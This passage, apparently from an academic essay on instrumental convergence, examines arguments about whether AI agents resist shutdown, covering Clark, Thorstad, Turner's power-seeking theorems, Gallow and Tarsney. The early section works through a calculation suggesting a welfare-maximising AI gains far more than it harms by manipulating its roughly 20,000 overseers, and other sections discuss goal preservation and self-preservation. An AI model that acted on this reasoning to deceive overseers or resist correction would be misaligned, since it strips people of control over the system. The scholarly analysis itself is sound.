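The conflicts over shutdown described so far come from errors in the objective. Clark argues that even an agent with the right goal, human welfare, can have a reason to weaken people's power to override it.

He first narrows down what counts as a welfare goal. "Minimise human suffering" doesn't qualify, because a world with no people in it has no suffering. Nor does a goal of counting smiles, if pictures of smiles would count. An agent with a real welfare goal needs people to exist and do well, so it has no reason to wipe them out. But it can make an override less likely without hurting the population, for example by making itself indispensable or misleading its overseers about what it does.

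An AI with an imperfectly specified goal has reason to stay on and keep its full capacity because overseers sometimes intervene when they shouldn't. The people who can override it mostly work for laboratories and regulators, and they may act because of legal liability, competition or political pressure, regardless of what would be best for the public.

Suppose the valley replaces its pump controller with one that fully accounts for the river and turns itself off in dry years. In one wet year in twenty, officials stop the pumps for reasons unrelated to the crop or the river. These stops lose the valley an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 8 = 0.28 a year. If the off switch had no other effect, a controller whose only goal was the valley's welfare would do better by weakening it.

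But officials can also use the switch to correct the controller's mistakes. Suppose the controller misreads one dry year in ten as wet, and officials always notice. The switch then saves 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.6 a year, which is more than the 0.28 it loses. A controller that accounts for its own error rate will therefore keep the switch, while one that assumes it never makes mistakes will count only the loss.

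Clark calls an agent *settled* if it assigns no value to human intervention, either as information about its goal or as a way of catching its errors. His argument applies only to settled agents. An agent that is unsure of its objective may want to keep the switch because it can learn from how people use it. The overconfident controller is settled, and it does worse at its own goal by weakening the switch, as Clark recognises. A more accurate controller might be right to think it would do better without the switch. If it misread only one dry year in a hundred, officials would save just 0.06 a year by correcting it and still lose 0.28 by interfering.

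Even a settled agent may find that weakening the switch isn't worth the effort and the risk of being caught. Clark adds that a well-behaved agent gives its overseers little reason to intervene, so it has little to gain from managing them.

A welfare goal might count manipulating officials as a harm, and Clark's main contribution is to calculate an upper limit on that harm. He assumes that the goal adds up everyone's welfare equally, and that manipulation harms only the officials themselves and can't take away more than all of their welfare. He estimates, very roughly, that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ 20,000 people, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Manipulating all of them could therefore destroy at most about 2.5 millionths of total welfare. If doing so raised total welfare by a thousandth, the gain would be about 400 times the harm.

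Overseers would have to make up at least a thousandth of the world's population, or about 8 million people, for the harm to outweigh a gain of that size. In a town of 10,000 overseen by 200 of its residents, the overseers would make up 2% of the population, and the goal could rule out manipulation that gained less than that.

This calculation depends on more than the agent being settled. A goal that forbids manipulation outright, instead of weighing it as one harm among others, rules it out no matter how few overseers there are. The harm would also grow with the size of the population if living under a machine that nobody can correct is bad for everyone, or if the manipulation misled the public as well as the officials. Clark also assumes, without offering evidence, that what the AI can achieve is as large as the total welfare of the population it serves. A system that could improve the world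 only very slightly might gain too little from manipulation to outweigh even the small harm to its overseers.

An agent can also make overrides less likely honestly, by being open about what it does so that people choose not to intervene. Clark calls a decline in overrides trust if the overseers still see the agent accurately and could still stop it, and capture if the agent has damaged their information or their ability to act together. He argues that a welfare goal favours trust over capture only if it values people's informed control for its own sake. Designers may easily leave this out because informed control is hard to measure, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the attributes that designers leave out end at their minimum values.

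Clark also gave eight AI models his premises, without using his own terms, to test whether they could reach his conclusion. Six concluded, in most of their answers, that such an agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging to its goal. In an earlier trial, three of the eight had rejected that inference because his wording put the override outside the agent's control. The test indicates that current systems can follow the argument, but a system can do so without being settled itself.

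He presents his view that most capable agents will be settled as a conjecture, and he concedes that the present evidence is against it. His main reason for the view is that current training improves behaviour against a fixed measure and doesn't build in uncertainty about the goal. But this addresses only half of his definition of "settled". When people train a system on their feedback, they are catching its errors, which could well teach it that correction is useful.

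### How far wrong does a goal have to be?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that AI systems may well be misaligned to some degree, but denies that disaster follows. His example is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is an undesirable goal but not a worrying one. He was responding to Carlsmith and others, two months before Clark wrote, and he also disputes the theorems about how many goals favour staying on.

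He argues that anyone who claims misalignment will lead to catastrophe must show that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Showing that power would be useful to them isn't enough, since their other goals may count against seizing it. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

He describes two kinds of error that might be large enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values something else so highly that an amount it could feasibly achieve would outweigh how bad it is to disempower people.

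Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example partly supports him, because wrong weights can do much less damage there than omissions. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being only half their proper weight. If the robot fully optimises this proxy, revenue and engagement finish at 6.3 each and diversity and well-being at 3.2 each. The true value is 19.0 out of a possible 20, compared with 14.1 when the proxy omitted diversity and well-being. The figures would differ under other constraints, but the theorem is about omissions and does not show that every error in an objective is ruinous.

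Rapid swamping is harder to guard against, because it can begin without any change in the agent's goal. The pump controller that counted half the harm to the river preferred to stop in a dry year. Suppose it gets better equipment and can grow ten times as much for the same harm to the river. It still values every unit of crop equally, although the valley can use only the first tenth. It now scores running in a dry year at 100 − 15 = 85, while the true value is still 10 − 30 = −20. Valuing every unit equally made no difference to whether the controller would accept being switched off when it had little capacity, but now gives it a strong reason to resist.

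Thorstad says that no known case of a learned goal going wrong comes close to the size of error that the catastrophe argument requires, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. In one failure he discusses, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests.

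Thorstad argues that more capable systems understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad replies that such a machine needn't understand its instructions so primitively. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would consider infecting everyone in that situation. The answer was no, because its aim would be to save lives without creating needless harm. He also got the answer that hoarding keys would be a poor way to win a game that gives points for opening chests.

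Two answers in a chat are weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means. GPT-4o could not give anyone a tumour, and we would expect a model trained to be helpful and harmless to say no. A system could also understand what people want without wanting it itself, as a con artist does. Clark similarly argues that when an agent can work out what its designers intended, this knowledge affects its choices only if its objective gives those intentions some weight. So Thorstad has a good reply to the fear that a capable machine will misunderstand its orders, but a weaker one to the fear that it will understand them and pursue something else.

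Thorstad also sets a higher standard than the argument about shutdown requires, because he asks whether misalignment leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The controller that counted a quarter of the harm to the river would not try to disempower humanity, but it would keep pumping through a dry year if it could block the switch with little enough effort. Such resistance could do real damage even if he is right that catastrophe is unlikely.

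Those who expect catastrophe have to show that training will produce errors of the size Thorstad describes, in agents with enough power to act on them. An argument about unlimited optimisation can't establish that for agents whose power is limited. Clark has to show that real systems place no value on correction, and that manipulating their overseers would be worth the effort and the risk. Thorstad needs evidence that moral understanding guides what systems do as well as what they say, and that it will continue to when they have much more to gain. Tests on weaker systems may not provide that evidence. Before it got the better pumps, the controller that counted half the harm would have passed every test of its willingness to stop.

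## How many possible goals favour staying on?

Bostrom argues that staying on helps an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. Later researchers tried to make this precise by counting how many goals favour staying on, and the simplest count takes only a few lines.

Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states. One is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. Its goal gives each state a reward. We know nothing about the goal, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, for example uniformly between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4. With n states other than shutdown, the probability is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/10 when n is 9.

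The agent also has more to lose from a forced shutdown when it has more alternatives. If each option's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest reward among shutdown and three alternatives is 0.8 on average, and with nine alternatives it is about 0.91. The reward for shutdown is 0.5 on average, so the average instrumental pressure against a forced shutdown is 0.3 with three alternatives and about 0.41 with nine.

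This count assumes that the agent can go straight to whichever state it likes best. It also assumes that, since we don't know the agent's goal, all possible rewards are equally likely. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) drops the first assumption and weakens the second.

### Two rooms and an off state

Their theory uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. Each state has its own reward, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. In the basic version, the agent always knows which state it is in. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted sum of rewards.

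Turner and colleagues fix the states and the possible moves, and ask what an optimal policy does as the rewards vary. In their main example, the agent starts between two rooms and can go left, go right or shut down. Once it has shut down or entered a room, it can't leave. Each room has an entrance and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the bottom corner but has to step back from the top corner at once.

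They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average if it always acted optimally:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, γ is the discount factor and R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s, γ) is the discounted sum of rewards under the best policy from s onwards, and E averages over the chosen range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum over future steps into an average per step. For example, a reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + ... = γ/(1 − γ), which the factor scales back to 1.

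If the rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets the same single reward forever. The bottom corner of the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the agent can stay in whichever corner has the higher reward. The bottom corner of the left-hand room is in between, at about 0.59 when the discount factor is 0.9, because the agent can collect the top corner's reward there, but only at every other step.

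Power in this sense belongs to a position and involves no other agents.

### What "most reward functions" means

The average in the formula depends on the distribution of reward functions. If we were sure the agent wanted only to be off, shutdown would have the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward function with its relabelled versions, which assign the same rewards to different states.

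Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
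| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six relabelled versions. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which each version has one vote. They define an action as better than another for "most" reward functions if it never loses such a vote, whichever reward function we begin with. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an action that always ties also never loses. They also prove that, under a further condition, the other action loses some of the votes.

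Counting every version equally is an assumption. According to a footnote in the paper, people may be much more likely to specify some versions than others.

### Why keeping options open wins the vote

Their theorem on preserving options compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world, which the agent can reach only through those actions. Suppose that everything the agent could do after the first action has a relabelled copy among the things it could do after the second. Then the second action, which leaves more options open, is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor.

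The proof starts with any reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right, and swaps the reward of each left-hand state with that of its right-hand counterpart. Going right is then strictly better, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it can do in the left-hand room. Repeating the swap restores the original rewards, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

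Some reward functions favour the right both before and after the swap. Suppose the top corner is worth 1 on the right and 0.9 on the left, and everything else is worth 0. A patient agent can earn 1 per step on the right but only 0.45 on the left, where it has to keep stepping out of the corner. After the swap it can earn 0.9 on the right and 0.5 on the left.

The paper's argument about shutdown relies on a different result, which covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. An impatient agent might choose shutdown to avoid a low-reward entrance, but an agent that maximises only its long-run average ignores the rewards it passes through on the way. For any given resting place, most reward functions make it best for such an agent to end up somewhere else, as long as it has others to choose from. Shutdown is a resting place the agent can never leave, so to avoid ending up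 there it must never enter. If the rewards in the two-room world are independent and uniform, going right is best for this agent with a probability of 47%, going left 29% and shutting down 24%.

The same result applies to any single place a robot could end up, including shutdown. It implies, for example, that a robot usually won't stay on one particular floor tile forever. But the robot can cross the tile and carry on, whereas it can't carry on once it is shut down.

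An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. In an example from the appendix, one junction has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, and the first gives access to everything the second does and more. But for two-thirds of reward functions, going to the first junction is a detour. Power is an average, so a few excellent outcomes can raise it even if the agent probably doesn't want them.

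The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which can overstate its power. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, for example, but doesn't know which it is. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of power that depends on the policies an agent actually knows about. Such an agent gains power by learning, and may do better with a few options it understands than with many it will never discover.

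### Agents that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli show that the count doesn't require optimal policies. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* from death to survival if changing its goal in some fixed way, such as swapping the utilities of death and the cherry, makes it favour survival whenever it previously favoured death. If n different changes all do this, and never produce the same altered goal twice, then the goals that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least n to 1. If ties count as survival, the goals that lead to survival make up at least n/(n + 1) of the relabelled versions. With nine alternatives to shutdown that is 9/10, the same figure as in the lottery, but without assuming how likely each reward is.

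The result holds for many kinds of agents, including those that choose better outcomes with higher probability, those that examine a few random options and take the best, satisficers (which accept anything above a threshold), and even agents that minimise their utility.

The Pac-Man table helps to explain why. A maximiser dies in two of the six cases, and so does a minimiser, when death is worth 0. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four it has an even chance of dying, because death and one of the fruits both meet the threshold. All three agents die a third of the time on average, as would an agent that chose at random, because death is one of three outcomes and none of these agents treats it differently from the others.

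The theorem therefore covers agents with very different reasons for surviving, including one with no reason. Omohundro's chess robot stays on because it has worked out that it can't win games when it is off, while a random player survives two times in three without working out anything. We can't tell from the count alone which kind of agent we have, although the words "seek power" in the title suggest the first.

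How many goals favour staying on also depends on whether the rewards attach to the agent's actions or to where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose going down is the only way to survive. If the rewards attach to the five moves themselves, at least four-fifths of the relabelled versions favour some other move, and the agent dies. If the rewards attach to where the agent ends up, most versions favour going down.

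An agent must also be competent enough that changing its goal changes its behaviour. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the temple, whichever treasure the programmers reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can probably reach much more of the level, and will go to different places for different rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. On this view, today's systems are safe partly because they can't yet carry out the long plans needed to resist shutdown. That was reasonable to say in 2022, but it becomes less reassuring as systems become more capable.

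They name three cases where the theorem either doesn't apply or isn't worrying: the agent has the right goal, its decisions aren't retargetable, or they are retargetable over moves but not over outcomes. Tarsney proves related results for finite decision trees in which an agent assigns a utility to each final outcome and receives no rewards along the way.

### Resources from places the agent does not care about

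Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion without counting goals. They ask when an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about, as the agent in their bit-burning example does.

The main idea is a *cheap lunch*, a plan that may need resources at first but returns at least as many and produces some new ones. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build and later generate more than that. If the agent could carry out such a plan in the region using resources that its best strategy elsewhere leaves spare, then at least one best strategy includes taking resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, every best strategy includes taking some.

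They use the model to argue against the view that powerful machines would ignore us because space has so much more energy. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds another 100 million on average. The asteroid belt may offer more, but the Earth's resources are still worth something to an agent that can have both. Anyone who claims that the agent would leave the Earth alone has to show that taking those resources would use up more than the agent would gain.

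The proofs hold for any agent that meets their conditions, regardless of how many possible goals would produce such an agent. Anyone who applies them to a real system has to show that it cares little about the places where people live. The proofs are also less useful for shutdown than for resources, because the agent in this model stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent its death only crudely, for instance by making all its actions useless once some region enters a certain state.

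### Nine ways of being off

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to theorems of this kind. In his June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad focuses on Turner and colleagues and makes three objections, one of which uses their counting argument against them.

He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose there are nine states outside. The probability that the best state is a harmless one is then:

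| Harmless states | States outside | Probability that a harmless state is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shutdown) | 9 | 1/10 |
| 9 | 9 | 1/2 |
| 81 | 9 | 9/10 |

The odds are even when there are nine harmless states and nine others, and 81 harmless states reverse the original result. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown then implies that most would enter Dreamland and stay there.

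Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad choices. If they accept the result, designers can easily fix the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard counting sheep and counting goats as nearly the same, they give up the way of counting goals that made it seem that few of them favour shutdown.

The second choice is better than he allows. If the agent values all nine dream states equally, they share a single reward, and the probability that Dreamland is best falls back to 1/10. So we should count outcomes that the agent might value differently. The drawback is that we then have to apply the same rule outside Dreamland. A robot that cares only whether someone gets coffee divides the nine outside states into those with coffee and those without. If nobody else makes coffee, shutdown belongs with the states without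 it, so a robot that wanted there to be no coffee would have no reason to stay on. The number of goals that favour staying on therefore depends on which differences between outcomes a goal can be about, and whoever draws up the theorem's list of states has to choose those differences.

Another reply is that a state counts as an option only if the agent can choose it. Dreamland lets the agent choose between nine states, whereas being off gives it no choice, however finely we describe what happens next. Suppose that after shutdown the world ends up in one of nine equally likely states, and the agent has no say in which. Shutdown is then worth the average of nine rewards. If rewards are drawn uniformly, the probability that this average beats the best of nine other rewards is only about 0.6%, so splitting shutdown into nine states makes it less attractive than before. Turner and colleagues count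 the courses that an agent's policies can bring about, so the objection works more clearly against a crude count of states than against their theorem.

Dreamland could still work as a safety device, but only for agents whose goals treat dreams and the outside world alike. A robot whose goal is to make real coffee would have no reason to choose it. An agent that did choose Dreamland would still be running, and it would lose its dreams if the people in charge cut its power, so it would have a reason to object to that too.

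### The goal that someone built

Thorstad's objection to relabelling is more damaging. Suppose an agent in the two-room world values shutdown at 3, the left-hand corners at 2, the right-hand corners at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one right-hand corner, we get an agent that goes right instead. But the first agent acts on its own values, and the second has no influence on it. As Clark also observes, the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any fixed agent.

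Thorstad denies it follows that the first agent was lucky and could easily have ended up with the other values after slightly different training. He considers his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and helping her is the best act in only six of them. This doesn't mean he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. He learned his values in an environment that favoured some over others, and adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

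Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They write that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions, but add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also warn that in real tasks the agent often can't observe the full state of the world, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent systems will seek power.

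Designers' efforts to make shutdown the best outcome help less when there are more alternatives. Suppose they manage to give shutdown a reward of 0.95, but the rewards of nine alternatives are still independent random draws between 0 and 1. Shutdown is then best with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63%, compared with 10% if its reward were random too. With 99 alternatives, the probability falls to 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%. So the more outcomes an agent can bring about, the more likely its designers are to have overlooked one with a higher reward than shutdown. This supports the worry about capable systems, but only to the extent that the errors in the other rewards are independent. Training that teaches a system not to harm people might lower the rewards of thousands of bad outcomes at once, as Thorstad's upbringing presumably did for him.

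There is also a gap between the rewards used in training and the goal the system ends up with. Turner and Tadepalli note that in many training methods the reward adjusts the network but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. They think different rewards would probably produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities, but they call this speculation. If it is wrong, we can learn little about the goals a system might have had by swapping the rewards on paper. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to address part of this problem by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training.

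The count is still useful as a starting estimate when we know what a system can do but nothing about its goals. It also means designers need to explain what in their training makes the system accept shutdown, since they can't assume that a goal chosen without considering shutdown will favour it. Once we know something about how a system was trained, that knowledge should quickly outweigh the count.

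### From staying on to taking over

Finally, Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people. He thinks the theorems support, at most, the claim that a system already trying to take over would resist being switched off. That claim wouldn't explain why the system wanted to take over.

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off some options, so a preference for open options doesn't settle how to treat people.

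Some consequences of the options theorem are reassuring. Turner and colleagues apply it to a robot moving through a room with a vase, and infer that optimal policies tend not to smash the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possibilities.

Their view on this point is close to Thorstad's. They present the claim about resources as a conjecture and say they don't yet formally understand when, if ever, power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The claim about shutdown doesn't depend on that conjecture.

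The stronger conclusion would require a model that includes other people, whose options the agent's choices could reduce. The two-room world has only one inhabitant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer, because one of their regions can represent the place where people live, and an agent that doesn't care about that region takes its resources whenever doing so helps it achieve its goal. But they assume that the agent doesn't care, and Thorstad says this still has to be established.

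## What does the argument predict about a particular system?

The proportion of possible goals that favour staying on is not enough to predict what one machine will do. Someone about to switch off a particular system may know nothing about its goal, or may know a good deal about the training that produced it. Philosophers have mostly studied the first case, by asking what a rational agent with random desires would do. Their results support parts of Bostrom's list, but they give weaker support for survival as a goal than one might expect.

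### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that things such as resources and technology would be useful to an agent that had them, and the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. We need the second claim to predict behaviour, and it doesn't follow from the first. Gallow could do more for his own ends as a billionaire, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that pursuing such things would have little downside for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires.

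To test the second claim, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires give a number to each way the world could turn out. We pick the numbers at random, subject to three conditions:

- Every world has the same average.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

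Each world's description includes what Sia does, so Sia may care about its own acts as well as their results. Gallow deliberately uses a weak definition of "convergent". An act is convergent if Sia chooses it from *n* available acts with a probability above 1/*n*.

If Sia has only two possible acts, whatever they are, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second, so neither is convergent. For example, if it can only accept or prevent a shutdown, and has nothing to decide afterwards, it is equally likely to prefer either.

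With three or more acts, Sia is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, while two others each depend on the toss of a fair coin. If the desires follow a bell curve, Sia chooses the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random numbers, which tends to be less extreme than a single random number, so it is less likely to be the highest on the menu. (It is also less likely to be the lowest.)

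This bias gives little support to the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind can't easily predict what it will do afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. If Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world, keeping it running may also leave more to chance than switching it off.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it choose the first prize. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two worlds it now likes better, while if it changes them, it gets a third world, which may be better or worse. When the values Sia now assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, the third is the highest only one time in three, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three. From its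 present point of view, changing its desires removes a choice, much as the restrictions on a robot's list of plans do.

This matters for shutdown because operators often stop a system to change it. Gallow accepts that an agent likely to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down for that purpose. Such an agent could therefore resist shutdown without valuing survival.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes this part of the thesis. It argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. That may be right, but Sia ranks its futures by its current desires. Any agent that plans this way will usually see a change of goal as a loss, even if accepting the change wouldn't be irrational.

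The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, which become available one per day, and the game ends when it takes one. One of its ten plans starts by taking the first day's prize, and the other nine start by waiting. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

The same reasoning does not always give a bias towards survival, as a counterexample from Gallow shows. Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game allows at most two rounds, Sia can stop at once, play once or play twice, so two of its three plans begin with playing. With bell-curve desires, it starts by playing about 64% of the time, slightly below two-thirds because playing also leaves more to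 chance. Replying to a reader of his draft, Gallow agreed that the bias towards having more choices later and the bias against leaving things to chance can favour different options, and said he had no idea which would be stronger in the reader's example.

The roulette game is unusual because only a player who risks death gets more choices. In an ordinary shutdown, the machine usually has many more choices if it stays on and none once it is off. Gallow says that protecting survival and keeping choices open may overlap in particular decisions, and a shutdown order seems to be one of them, so his result is less reassuring about shutdown than it first sounds. It does imply that a system with nothing left to decide has no general tendency to prefer staying on.

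He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either. In a decision with many options, a bias towards the dangerous ones may still leave each of them improbable.

The model's weakest assumption is that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. A robot that wants coffee likes nearly every world in which someone gets coffee, so from how much it likes one of them we can infer something about thousands of others. Gallow's percentages apply to an agent whose desires have no such pattern, and few of the agents people would want to build are like that.

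Clark replies to Gallow that we can know the direction of the incentive without a distribution over goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, it follows from the goal itself that an agent shut down too early will achieve less. He is right, but he starts with an agent that has a lasting goal, whereas Gallow asks how often a random agent would have a goal that favours staying on. Clark also concedes that we can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

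### When no option gives more power

Tarsney assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. He requires only that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves a utility function equally probable, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Utilities may be correlated in any way that fits these conditions.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power than the other. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the stronger position, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Which of these holds depends on what "more power" means. Tarsney describes a position by the lotteries it offers, meaning the sets of probabilities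 the agent can give to the possible outcomes, and compares four definitions:

| What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Strict |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and room to improve on each in any direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and others | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and room to improve on each in any direction | Strict |

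An example shows why the third definition gives so little. In position A, a robot delivers coffee with probability 1/2, tea with 1/3 and water with 1/6. In position B, it can choose between two lotteries. One gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and water with 1/6, which is the lottery in A with coffee and tea swapped. The other gives tea with probability 2/3, and coffee and water with 1/6 each. So after the swap, B contains everything in A and one more lottery. But any robot that prefers coffee to tea chooses A, and any that prefers tea to coffee chooses B, so the extra lottery makes a random robot no more likely to choose B.

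Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can veto one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other three perfect is certain to get a perfect outcome with the veto, but has only a 5/6 chance with the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the veto and a 1/2 chance with the boost. Tarsney's assumptions allow most random agents to be like the first, in which case most will choose the veto, or like the second, in which case most will choose the boost.

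If operators offer a system a swap, such as less computing power in return for wider permissions, they can't tell whether it will see the swap as a restriction unless they know something about its goal. Shutdown is easier to judge because the system loses options and gains almost none in return, but resisting shutdown may close off other options that the system wants.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities change expected utility only slightly.

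Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 0.91, its worst is worth 0.09, and its present prospects are worth 0.5. To gain absolute power, it would accept up to a 50% risk of its worst outcome. If its present prospects were worth 0.85, it would accept only about a 7% risk. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more informative about superhuman systems with a real chance of controlling events, and much less informative about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't have everything and attempts at power carry great risks.

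Power in this sense doesn't require having power over anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of very deferential friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers ordering a pizza. If any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different things and are no longer willing to give way.

### From usefulness to a reason

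Gallow questions whether an agent will pursue everything useful to it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the earlier assumption that an agent has a reason to pursue something because it is useful.

On a widely held view, which Sharadin accepts, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has no such reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore also needs the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. Whether that is true depends on what "promotes" means. Sharadin considers two kinds of definition, one based on probability and one on how well the action fits the goal. He argues that neither supports the premise and that accepting either weakens the case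 for Bostrom's conclusion.

One difficulty for a probabilistic account is choosing what to compare the action with. Suppose the coffee robot has a 90% chance of success if it goes straight to the kitchen, 80% if it first copies itself onto a second machine, and 10% if it does nothing. Copying raises the chance of success compared with doing nothing but lowers it compared with going straight to the kitchen. We could therefore say that copying promotes the goal, relative to doing nothing, and still expect the robot not to do it.

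The argument about restrictions only compares the best an agent can achieve with and without the restriction, so it doesn't depend on an account of promotion. Sharadin's objection therefore weakens the claim that agents have reason to acquire vast resources more than it weakens the claim that they have reason to avoid a binding restriction.

He also points out that philosophers have used arguments of this form for much more optimistic conclusions. On one common reading, Kant argued that people have reason to want a world where they help one another, because their powers are limited and they will sometimes need help, whatever their goals. This wouldn't reassure Bostrom, who allows that an agent might serve its goal by behaving well in some situations, but expects its behaviour to change as soon as destroying humanity would serve the goal better.

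### What training leaves open

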